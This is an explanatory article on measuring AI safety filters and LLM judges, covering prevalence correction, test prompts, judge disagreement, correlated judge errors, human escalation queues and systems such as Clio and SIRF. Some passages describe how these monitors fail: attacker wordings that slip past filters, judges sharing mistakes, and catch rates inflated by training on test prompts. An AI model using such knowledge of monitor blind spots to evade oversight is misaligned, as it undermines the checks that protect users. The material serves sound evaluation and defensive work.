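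A published prevalence of a few hundredths of a percent is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports the judge's error rates, the number of human labels behind them, and whether it corrected the figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows how to report this by printing the raw rates next to the corrected ones. It used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with a recall of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At these error rates, the formula corrects a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but hardly changes one of 20%.

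### Combining judges with human labels

Recent papers disagree about how best to combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. They estimate those rates from a calibration set, which contains examples labelled by both people and the judge. They also work out how to divide the labelling between violations and harmless requests. Under their rule, the calibration set for the invented service's judge would contain about 128 harmless requests for every violation, because specificity matters much more than recall.

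The main alternative is prediction-powered inference. It starts with the judge's flag rate on all traffic and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the calibration set, so the estimate goes down if people find fewer violations than the judge does. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts according to how well they predict the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as possible for yes-or-no labels.

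Their proof assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the same traffic. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of positive examples differs between the calibration set and the traffic. Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased in that case, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. The bias can be very large when violations are rare. Suppose the invented service calibrates its judge on a set that is half violations, as many test sets are. The judge misses 5% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, so the share of the set that people label as violations is 2.45 percentage points higher than the share the judge flags. Prediction-powered inference adds this difference to the judge's 0.11% flag rate on the traffic, which gives a prevalence of about 2.6%, some 256 times the true figure.

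A random calibration set avoids the bias, but at this prevalence the judge adds very little. If people label 10,000 random requests and the company ignores the judge, the standard error is 0.01 percentage points, as large as the prevalence. Basic prediction-powered inference raises it to 0.032 points, because the judge's false flags are ten times as common as violations. PPI++ has only 8% less variance than human labels alone, while a Rogan–Gladen estimate based on the same labels has about eleven times as much. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, the judge would need to be right about 99.99% of the time on both violations and non-violations to break even.

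Judges help much more where violations are common. If a tenth of the requests in a group are violations, the same judge with PPI++ would cut the variance of the estimate by 93%, about as much as collecting fifteen times as many human labels. This is a reason to sample by risk score first and use the judge within the high-scoring group. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless requests with high scores tend to resemble violations and the judge is likely to make more mistakes on them.

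Reusing one set of error rates for several models can also mislead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference.

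When violations are rare, even a tiny change in J can distort the prevalence estimate. Suppose the invented service launches a new model whose longer answers lower the judge's specificity from 99.9% to 99.85%. J falls by only 0.0005, but if the company keeps using the old error rates, its estimate of prevalence rises from 0.01% to 0.063%. The dashboard would show a sixfold increase in violations, although only the length of the answers had changed.

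### OpenAI's estimates of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are in the range where these errors matter. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions, and OpenAI then estimated how often such conversations occur in live traffic.

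OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures, and that later measurements may not be comparable. It also acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations. In the announcement, OpenAI gives no confidence intervals or detection error rates, and doesn't explain whether the figures are raw or corrected. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some users twice.

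Ten months later, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% suicide figure to 900 million users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week. NPR added a caveat about the number of users, but the share is uncertain too. If the 0.15% were a raw rate and the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, the true number would be about 900,000. If the detector flagged no one wrongly but found only 70% of the users at risk, the number would be about 1.9 million.

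Even a good detector could wrongly flag 0.05% of users in a week. If a typical user sends 50 messages a week and one flagged message is enough to count that user, this would take only one false flag per 100,000 messages.

OpenAI's newer figures measure the model's answers, so they don't update the estimate of how often users are in distress. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI reported that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI uses simulated conversations partly because real ones are rare. For its 2025 announcement, it chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad answers, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

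### Test prompts

A company can run similar tests on its live filter by sending test prompts through the same route as users' requests and recording how many the filter catches. It doesn't matter that violations are rare among users' requests, because the company decides how many to send.

Suppose the invented service sends 40 test violations an hour and its filter normally catches 36. If recall falls to 50%, the filter catches about 20. An alarm that goes off when the filter catches fewer than 30 would detect the failure within an hour almost every time and would give a false alarm about once a month. The cumulative-sum test on blocked requests took six to seven days to detect the same failure.

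A good test set covers each policy, language and product. It can draw on confirmed violations from past audits and investigations, and on attacks that testers have devised. It should also include harmless requests that resemble violations, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

The test set also has to be large enough. Grynets and colleagues tested a guardrail on 29 labelled cases and sensibly reported recall separately from the false-block rate. Even if all 29 had been violations and the guardrail had caught every one, its true recall could have been as low as 90%.

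Test prompts become less useful over time because developers who see the same failures every week will fix them, sometimes by training the filter on the test prompts themselves. The catch rate then rises without any improvement on other requests. A company can keep part of the set fixed to allow comparisons over time, and replace the rest each month to check whether improvements carry over to prompts the developers haven't seen. It also has to recheck the correct answers whenever it changes its policy.

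Test traffic needs its own label in the log. The invented service sends 40 test violations an hour, or 960 a day, nearly as many as its users send. Counting them as user traffic would add 864 blocks a day, about 8%, and almost double the apparent number of violations. The filter must not have access to the label, or it could treat test prompts differently. Test accounts also need an exemption from automatic suspension, or the service will ban them and the tests will stop.

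Test accounts can also differ from real ones in ways that affect the result. The non-profit Common Sense Media used more than a dozen accounts to test whether ChatGPT's version for teenagers alerts parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Alerts often came late or not at all, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts. Recording each account's age, settings and history with every test would help settle such disputes.

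A falling catch rate on test prompts is strong evidence that something has broken, such as a faulty update, a wrong threshold or an outage in one region, but a steady rate is weaker evidence that all is well. If attackers find a new wording that halves the filter's recall on live violations, a 90% catch rate on test prompts stays at 90% until someone adds that wording to the set. The catch rate also isn't an estimate of recall on live traffic, because that recall depends on what real attackers send.

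### Detecting new kinds of violation

Sandoval and Topcu designed Regime-Conditional Verification to detect unfamiliar violations without waiting for human labels. Its probes estimate the chance that a classifier's verdict conflicts with the company's policy. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed violations, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless items blocked by mistake. The system reverses a verdict when the probe estimates that it is more likely wrong than right. When the number of doubtful verdicts rises above its usual level, the system raises an alarm, and people label a few hundred recent items to retrain the probes.

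Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. The share of harmless items blocked fell in three of the six classifier-dataset combinations and rose in the other three. The sharpest rise was from 1.8% to 8.8%, for a classifier called Beaver. The language model GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels treated as correct, which matched the datasets' human labels on about 92% to 93% of items.

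To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu added ten kinds of harmful content that the probes had not seen in training, one kind at a time and in growing amounts. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but typically only once the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. At the invented service that would be more than a million requests a day, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would detect a campaign of a few thousand requests. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any new material. In another test with several campaigns in a row, two later campaigns raised no alarm because the earlier ones had become part of the baseline.

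When retraining the probes doesn't restore performance, the method's last resort is to retrain the classifier itself. Sandoval and Topcu did this once, after a simulated disinformation campaign, using 480 labelled items. They compared the versions on 3,420 other items, of which 678 were unsafe:

| System | Recall | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| Original classifier with probes | 78.6% | 3.2% |
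| Retrained classifier | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Retrained classifier with probes | 79.1% | 3.1% |

Retraining alone raised recall by 6.3 percentage points and the rate of wrong blocks by 2.8 points. If the invented service's filter changed by the same amounts, each day it would catch 63 more violations and block about 281,000 more harmless requests. Adding the probes removed the extra wrong blocks but also about half of the gain in recall, so the retrained classifier with probes was barely better than the original classifier with probes.

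The retraining may not have been necessary. Sandoval and Topcu turned to it because the original classifier, even with retrained probes, kept failing a check on 300 labelled items. After the retraining, they tested the original classifier with probes on a new set of 300, and it failed again. But only 47 of those items were unsafe, so each one it missed lowered recall by about two percentage points. It passed on a larger set of 2,820 items.

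## Disagreement between classifiers, judges and people

Audits and test prompts only work if someone knows the right decision for each request. A cheaper signal comes from comparing decisions that a service already has in its log. A filter, a judge, a human reviewer and a shadow policy may all assess the same request, and they often reach different verdicts. Four comparisons are common:

| Comparison | What a disagreement may reveal |
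|---|---|
| Fast classifier against later judge | a weak classifier, a new kind of traffic, or two checks with different tasks |
| Judge against judge | an unclear rule, or a judge that is weaker or stricter than the other |
| Judge against human | a mistake by either one, or a rule with two reasonable readings |
| Shadow policy against the policy in force | which decisions a proposed change would alter |

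Some disagreements between a classifier and a judge involve no mistake. If a user asks for a fake bank message and the model refuses, an input filter should flag the request, while a judge that grades only the answer should pass the refusal. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) avoids this confusion by giving each conversation two labels. "Intent" records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and "content" records whether harmful material appeared. When only intent is flagged, the model usually refused. When only content is flagged, a retrieved document may have brought harmful material into an innocent conversation.

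The invented service's filter blocks 10,899 requests on a normal day. Its judge, which catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, flags 10,949. If the two make mistakes independently, they both flag 865 requests and disagree about another 20,118. All but 140 of those disagreements are over harmless requests that one of the two wrongly flagged.

The daily total of disagreements is mostly noise, but a sudden change in one topic is informative. Suppose a new scam brings 400 requests a day that the filter misses, and the judge catches 380 of them. The total number of requests that only the judge flags rises by just 4%, but if fraud usually accounts for 500 of them a day, the fraud count rises by 76%.

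### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two judges grade 10,000 conversations:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Judge A passes | 10 | 9,975 | 9,985 |
| Total | 15 | 9,985 | 10,000 |

Raw agreement is 9,980 out of 10,000, or 99.8%. That sounds excellent, but two judges that each flagged 15 conversations at random would agree on about 99.7% of them, because nearly everything passes. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this chance agreement:

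kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each judge flags 0.15% of conversations. By chance, both would flag a given conversation with probability 0.0015 × 0.0015 and both would pass it with probability 0.9985 × 0.9985, for a total chance agreement of 0.9970. The observed agreement is 0.9980, so kappa is (0.9980 − 0.9970) ÷ (1 − 0.9970), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

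Kappa falls when violations are rare, even if the judges are just as accurate as before. The next table shows this for two judges that make independent mistakes, each catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 0.1% of everything else.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.0% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.07 |

When 10% of conversations are violations, most flags are correct and the judges mostly flag the same conversations. At the invented service's prevalence of 0.01%, most flags are false alarms, and two independent judges rarely raise the same false alarm. A team that required a kappa of at least 0.6 would accept these judges at the higher prevalence and reject them at the lower one.

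Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found large gaps between raw and chance-corrected agreement in safety grading. Six judges graded answers to two sets of prompts, one about advice and automated decisions in fields such as finance, and the other about violence and other overt harms. They measured corrected agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges.

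| English answers | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Advice: is the answer safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Violence: did the model refuse? | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Violence: is the answer safe? | 92.0% | 0.60 |

The judges agreed almost perfectly on which answers in the advice set were refusals, because hardly any were. They agreed slightly less often than expected by chance on whether the advice was safe, partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. A more accurate judge wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the rule should be. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance.

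The counts behind both figures are more useful on a dashboard. In the worked example, both judges flag the same 5 conversations, and each flags 10 that the other passes. They agree on 5 of the 25 conversations that at least one of them flags, or 20%. This share also falls when violations are rare, but the team can see from the counts that it has 20 conversations to look at.

The dashboard should also break down disagreements by topic, and by model if the service runs several. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two judges agreed on whether to give a failing score at 99.1% of 72,587 scoring points. Each case was scored on seven dimensions, and for most models the judges disagreed on at least one dimension in fewer than 10% of cases. The rate was 30.3% for Llama 3.3 and 29.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two judges.

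### Unclear rules and strict judges

When two capable judges apply the same written rule and reach different verdicts, the rule may have a gap. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models from different companies the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The judges then decided whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among three or more raters, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the document's principles.

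The method of combining the judges' verdicts also made a large difference. In the scenarios where the five models' answers differed most, all five failed the check 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when any one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues generated their scenarios to force conflicts between values, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary traffic.

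Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, use such disagreements to repair the rules. A language model traces each disagreement to a passage in the rule and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Their harassment rule now has more than 300 lines. They tested this on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the detailed rules, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. The small model GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often as the stronger ones, which suggests it couldn't apply such a long rule reliably.

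More consistent labels aren't necessarily more accurate. If a detailed rule wrongly exempted all fiction, the judges would agree with one another but miss every violation written as a story.

Judges can also differ in how strict they are. In *BMMS* (2026), the main judge found that GPT-4o broke a hard constraint in its own specification on 35.0% of 40 test prompts. On the same prompts, a judge from Google put the figure at 22.5%, and one from OpenAI put it at 42.5%. But only one pair of tested models traded places when the main judge's ranking was compared with the other two. A company that replaces its judge should therefore expect a shift in its violation rate, and should run both judges on the same traffic for a while to measure it.

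### Clio: a judge against Anthropic's classifiers

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic published in December 2024, describes a system that groups conversations by topic so that analysts can study usage without reading individual chats. It also compares Anthropic's safety classifiers with a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave each conversation in a random sample from Claude.ai a concern score from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues compared each topic's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across topics was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall exactly together.

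Topics with many flags but low concern scores were possible false alarms. They included:

- requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because the personal details in them resemble the tracking of individuals, which Anthropic forbids
- programming questions related to security or networks
- combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, which are full of attacks, weapons and damage

The classifiers may have missed violations in topics with high concern scores but few flags. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, even though these translations broke Anthropic's policy. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes. A missed flag didn't always mean the user got a harmful answer, since the model could still refuse.

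Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the ground truth when assessing the classifiers. They relied on a check of 200 conversations, in which the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. This is good evidence that the judge can put conversations in roughly the right order, which is what finding suspicious topics requires. It is weaker evidence that the judge is right when it disagrees with a classifier, because a judge that was consistently too strict could have the same rank correlation.

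The choice of conversations is a bigger problem. Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged half of the 200, and the other half were picked at random. Both halves probably contained few violations that the classifiers had missed, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge identifies them.

The comparison also can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the classifiers share, because a topic that both rate as harmless shows no disagreement. Averaging by topic hides other errors. If a third of the conversations in a topic are violations and the classifiers flag a third, the rates match even if the classifiers flag the wrong conversations.

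The examples of false alarms are still convincing, because a paladin's armour class is plainly harmless. The roleplay figure is harder to interpret, because a 31% flag rate is a failure only if many of the unflagged conversations broke the rules, and that depends on what the policy allows in fiction. Anthropic took no automatic action based only on these topic groups, and Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's results as a starting point for investigation.

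### Shadow policies

The comparison between a shadow policy and the policy in force is easier to interpret, because both make the same kind of decision about the same requests. At Uber, a new guardrail policy must first pass tests on clear-cut cases, known attacks and samples of live traffic. It then runs as a shadow policy on a sample of live requests before it enforces its decisions in a limited rollout. If it fails at any stage, the old policy stays in force. A person has to approve every activation.

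An example shows why Pal and colleagues don't treat these disagreements as error rates. Suppose the invented service runs a shadow policy on a full day of traffic:

| | Violations | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies block | 861 | 6,139 | 7,000 |
| Only the current policy blocks | 39 | 3,860 | 3,899 |
| Only the shadow policy blocks | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Neither blocks | 40 | 9,988,061 | 9,988,101 |

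The log contains only totals, which show that the two policies disagreed on 4,899 requests. The shadow policy could be much better or much worse than the current one and still produce that number. Reviewers could read all 4,899 requests in about 82 hours, at a minute each, and would find that the shadow policy catches 21 more violations and blocks 2,920 fewer harmless requests. That is enough to choose between the policies, because mistakes they share don't affect the difference between them.

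Reviewing only the requests on which the two policies disagree isn't enough to calculate either policy's recall or false-positive rate. Reviewers would also need to know about the 40 violations that neither policy blocks and the 6,139 harmless requests that both block. For this reason, Uber has people check a sample of the cases on which its judge and guardrail agree, as well as the disagreements, before including any of them in its reported error rates.

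Shared mistakes are likely in Uber's design. A new policy there is usually a revised list of permitted and forbidden requests for the same classifier, so an attack that the classifier can't recognise would probably get past both versions without causing a disagreement. When Pal and colleagues test a revision, they keep the examples that prompted the change separate from those used to evaluate it, and they put all variants of one attack campaign in the same group. Otherwise, a policy could pass by blocking near-copies of requests that its designers had already studied.

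### Mistakes that judges share

Agreement between checks would be good evidence that a verdict is correct if the checks made independent mistakes. At the invented service, 855 of the 865 requests that both the filter and the judge flag would then be violations, a precision of 99%, although each check alone has a precision of less than 9%.

Language models' mistakes are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more overlap in their errors. Used as judges, the models overrated weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

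Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same effect in judges that choose the better of two answers. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the judges were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

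Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Berlin and Swanda require it because, they argue, models from one family share biases. But Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges on the safety data from 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On the general test, however, the three strongest judges alone were more accurate than the mixed group.

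Some of the apparent overlap in the judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the test data, since good judges will all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. If 3% of labels were wrong and two judges made independent mistakes on 5% of questions, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, which made so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels could hardly affect the result.

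Using a different kind of model as the judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of one decision model, even when they had more computing time to reason. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four groups of three models and found that many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous.

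The next table shows the invented service's filter and judge at different correlations. A correlation of 0.2 is close to the average for the ten open judges, and 0.56 is the figure for the three strongest. Both values come from judges choosing between two answers rather than looking for rare violations, so the table is only an illustration.

| Correlation of errors | Violations both flag | Harmless requests both flag | Precision of joint flags | Violations both miss |
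|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 855 | 10 | 99% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 868 | 2,008 | 30% | 18 |
| 0.56 | 892 | 5,604 | 14% | 42 |

Even a modest correlation lowers the precision of joint flags from 99% to 30%. A service that suspended accounts whenever its filter and judge agreed would then be wrong in most cases. Disagreements would fall from about 20,100 a day to 16,100, or to 8,900 at the higher correlation, so the dashboard would appear to improve even though the second check had become less useful.

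### Judges against people, and people against each other

Human labels are the usual way to check whether judges that agree are also right. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), kappa between judges and human annotators was 0.71 for a model's reasoning and 0.74 for its final answers. The judges' scores correlated with the annotators' scores slightly better than the annotators' scores did with each other. The test used only 80 examples, balanced across types of failure. Failures are rarer on live traffic, which would lower kappa.

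An overall match rate can hide a category in which the judge fails. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 answers, and an automated judge gave 72 of them the same label, for a kappa of 0.56. The judge agreed with the person on 67 of the 74 answers that the person had labelled as compliance, refusal or a request for clarification, but on only 5 of the other 31. The judge's labels came from three versions of a prompt for the same model, and agreement among those versions couldn't have revealed the problem.

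When a judge and a person disagree, the judge isn't always at fault. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five judges with that of three people on 500 answers. It attributes 61.5% of 39 disagreements about harmfulness to borderline severity, 25.6% to cultural context and only 12.8%, or five cases, to real errors by the judges. (The paper also reports 89.6% agreement on harmfulness, which would leave 52 disagreements, so the breakdown may be incomplete.)

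People disagree even when they are given a written rule. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten annotators assessed each item against a written rule. Their individual labels matched the dataset's labels, which a language model had produced, 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% of the time for answers written to fall close to the line between safe and unsafe.

Berlin and Swanda compared three people with three language models, all using the same detailed rules, on 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the broadest category, the people disagreed among themselves on about 30% of conversations and the models on about 8%. For harassment, the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%. The models' greater agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because models also share mistakes, but Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the human and model majorities differed and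 found two kinds of human error. Some people had treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so theyَ filed a case under financial harm but not under non-violent crime. Others had reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rule.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of disagreement among reviewers into three groups, each with its own remedy. Some reviewers misunderstand the task, for example by grading the user's question when they should grade only the answer, and need better training. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, and the company needs to clarify it. It may be unclear, for instance, whether a ban on offensive language applies to a teacher quoting it. Reviewers may also hold different values, in which case the company has to decide whose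 view should count. The last two causes overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

Asking reviewers to explain every label is slow, and their explanations may not reflect how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each reviewer's habits from past labels. They mark which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, occur in each text, then fit a simple model of which concepts lead a given reviewer to call a text unsafe. When language models acted as the reviewers, the fitted models predicted more than 80% of labels correctly. Because up to a fifth of labels remain unexplained, the method is better at finding patterns across hundreds of labels than at explaining one disputed case. On a dataset of human labels, it also found that demographic groups differed systematically in what they considered unsafe, which a majority vote would have hidden.

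## Escalations to human reviewers

People can't read everything that software flags, so companies pass flagged cases through a series of checks, each slower and more expensive than the one before. Most cases don't reach the final check.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how ChatGPT conversations and accounts are escalated to human reviewers. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag conversations and accounts. Trained reviewers read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and the account's past behavior. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. A small number of cases go to an in-depth investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban.

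OpenAI gives no figures for any of these stages. A dashboard that covered all of them would need roughly the following:

| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | a filter or judge marks a request, conversation or account | flags per day, by policy |
| Second automated check | a slower model closes the weakest cases | share closed, violations in a sample of closed cases |
| Reviewer | a person confirms or rejects the flag | waiting time, backlog, share confirmed |
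| Specialist | an expert investigates the account's history | cases received, time to decision, share confirmed |
| Account action | the company warns, restricts or bans the user | actions by type, reversals on appeal, banned users who return |
| Report to police | the company passes the case to the authorities | cases considered, cases referred, what the police found |

Cases don't always go through the stages in this order. A bomb threat may go straight to a specialist, and a company may ban a user while its staff are still debating whether to call the police.

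### Reviewer capacity

Suppose the invented service sent all its 10,899 daily blocked requests to human reviewers, who spent five minutes on each. That would take about 908 reviewer-hours a day, or some 150 people reading for six hours each. They would spend 833 of those hours on harmless requests.

A second automated check makes the job manageable. If it keeps 95% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, the day's blocks divide like this:

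| | Violations | Harmless requests | Total | Precision | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 | 8% | 908 |
| Kept by the second check | 855 | 500 | 1,355 | 63% | 113 |
| Closed by the second check | 45 | 9,499 | 9,544 | 0.5% | none |

About 19 people could now do the work, but the service closes 45 real violations a day without anyone reading them. The filter still blocked those requests, but nobody checks the other activity on those users' accounts. The 100 violations that the filter missed never enter the queue.

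The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic, since a novelist's murder scene can look dangerous to both. The next table shows what happens if the second check keeps more of the filter's wrong blocks:

| Share of wrong blocks kept | Cases for reviewers | Precision | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,355 | 63% | 113 |
| 20% | 2,855 | 30% | 238 |
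| 50% | 5,855 | 15% | 488 |

The second check would probably also keep a few more true cases, but at most 45 a day, compared with thousands of false ones.

To find out which row it is in, a company has to test the second check on requests that its own filter blocked, rather than on a general test set. For example, people could label 1,000 random blocks before the second check runs on them. Reviewers should also keep reading a sample of the closed cases. At the invented service, reading 200 of them a day would take about 17 hours of reviewer time and find roughly one violation.

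### Queue measures

Two obvious measures, the number of cases and the share that reviewers confirm, can both improve when the second check gets worse. Suppose an update makes the check so strict that it escalates only 50% of real violations and 1% of false alarms. Reviewers now receive 550 cases instead of 1,355 and confirm 82% instead of 63%, and their workload falls to 46 hours. Every measure on the dashboard looks better, but the service now closes 450 violations a day without human review, ten times as many as before.

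Backlogs can last much longer than the faults that cause them. Suppose a team normally receives 1,355 cases a day and can handle 1,400. If the filter's false-positive rate doubles, 1,855 cases arrive each day, and after five days 2,275 are waiting. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a new case then waits more than a day and a half. Once an engineer fixes the filter, the team can handle only 45 more cases a day than it receives, so it needs about seven weeks to clear the backlog.

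Most teams would handle urgent cases first, so a dashboard needs to show waiting times separately for each level of severity. An average over the whole queue could combine threats that waited ten minutes with spam that waited two weeks. Averages of closed cases also exclude everything still waiting, so a team that always takes the newest case can report a short average wait while its oldest cases are never reviewed. The age of the oldest open case at each level reveals this.

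Appeals are one of the few sources of information about wrong decisions against users, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose the service suspends 200 accounts a day, 40 users appeal and reviewers restore 10 accounts. The reversal rate is 25% as a share of appeals and 5% as a share of suspensions. Neither figure is the share of suspensions that were wrong, because some innocent users give up or open another account, and some guilty users appeal. To estimate that share, the company has to re-examine a random sample of all suspensions, including those nobody appealed, and the second reviewer shouldn't know the first one's reasons. Charts should plot reversals by the date of the original decision, since appeals may arrive weeks later.

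### SIRF, a second check in production

*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second check deployed at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. After a faster classifier, a tree model, flags an account, a language model with 8 billion parameters examines it. The company trained the language model on synthetic documents about roughly a hundred of its policies. The language model outputs only a verdict, and the probability of the verdict's first token serves as its confidence score.

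SIRF automatically escalates the flagged accounts it most confidently classifies as risky, about 10% of the total, and releases those it most confidently classifies as harmless. These releases correct about a fifth of the older tree model's false positives. The uncertain cases stay under the tree model's original restrictions instead of going to human reviewers. Wu and colleagues count the escalations as automatic handling, so a person may not have reviewed an escalated account.

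The main measure is the share of risky accounts the model finds when its precision, the share of marked accounts that really are risky, is at least 95%. SIRF found 71.3%, compared with 56.2% for the same base model without the policy training. But precision depends heavily on how many accounts are risky, and in the test 596 of 1,000 were. At this threshold SIRF wrongly marked about 22 of the other 404 accounts. With the same error rates on the invented service's blocks, where only 8% are violations, its precision would fall from 95% to about 54%. A service with so few violations could not safely copy the automatic escalation.

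The releases use a lower standard. Their threshold gives a precision of 85% to 90% on the test accounts, so 10% to 15% of the accounts it would release were not harmless. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SIRF is more overconfident than the model without policy training. This doesn't affect the sorting, which only needs the scores to rank accounts correctly, but a dashboard shouldn't present a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a violation.

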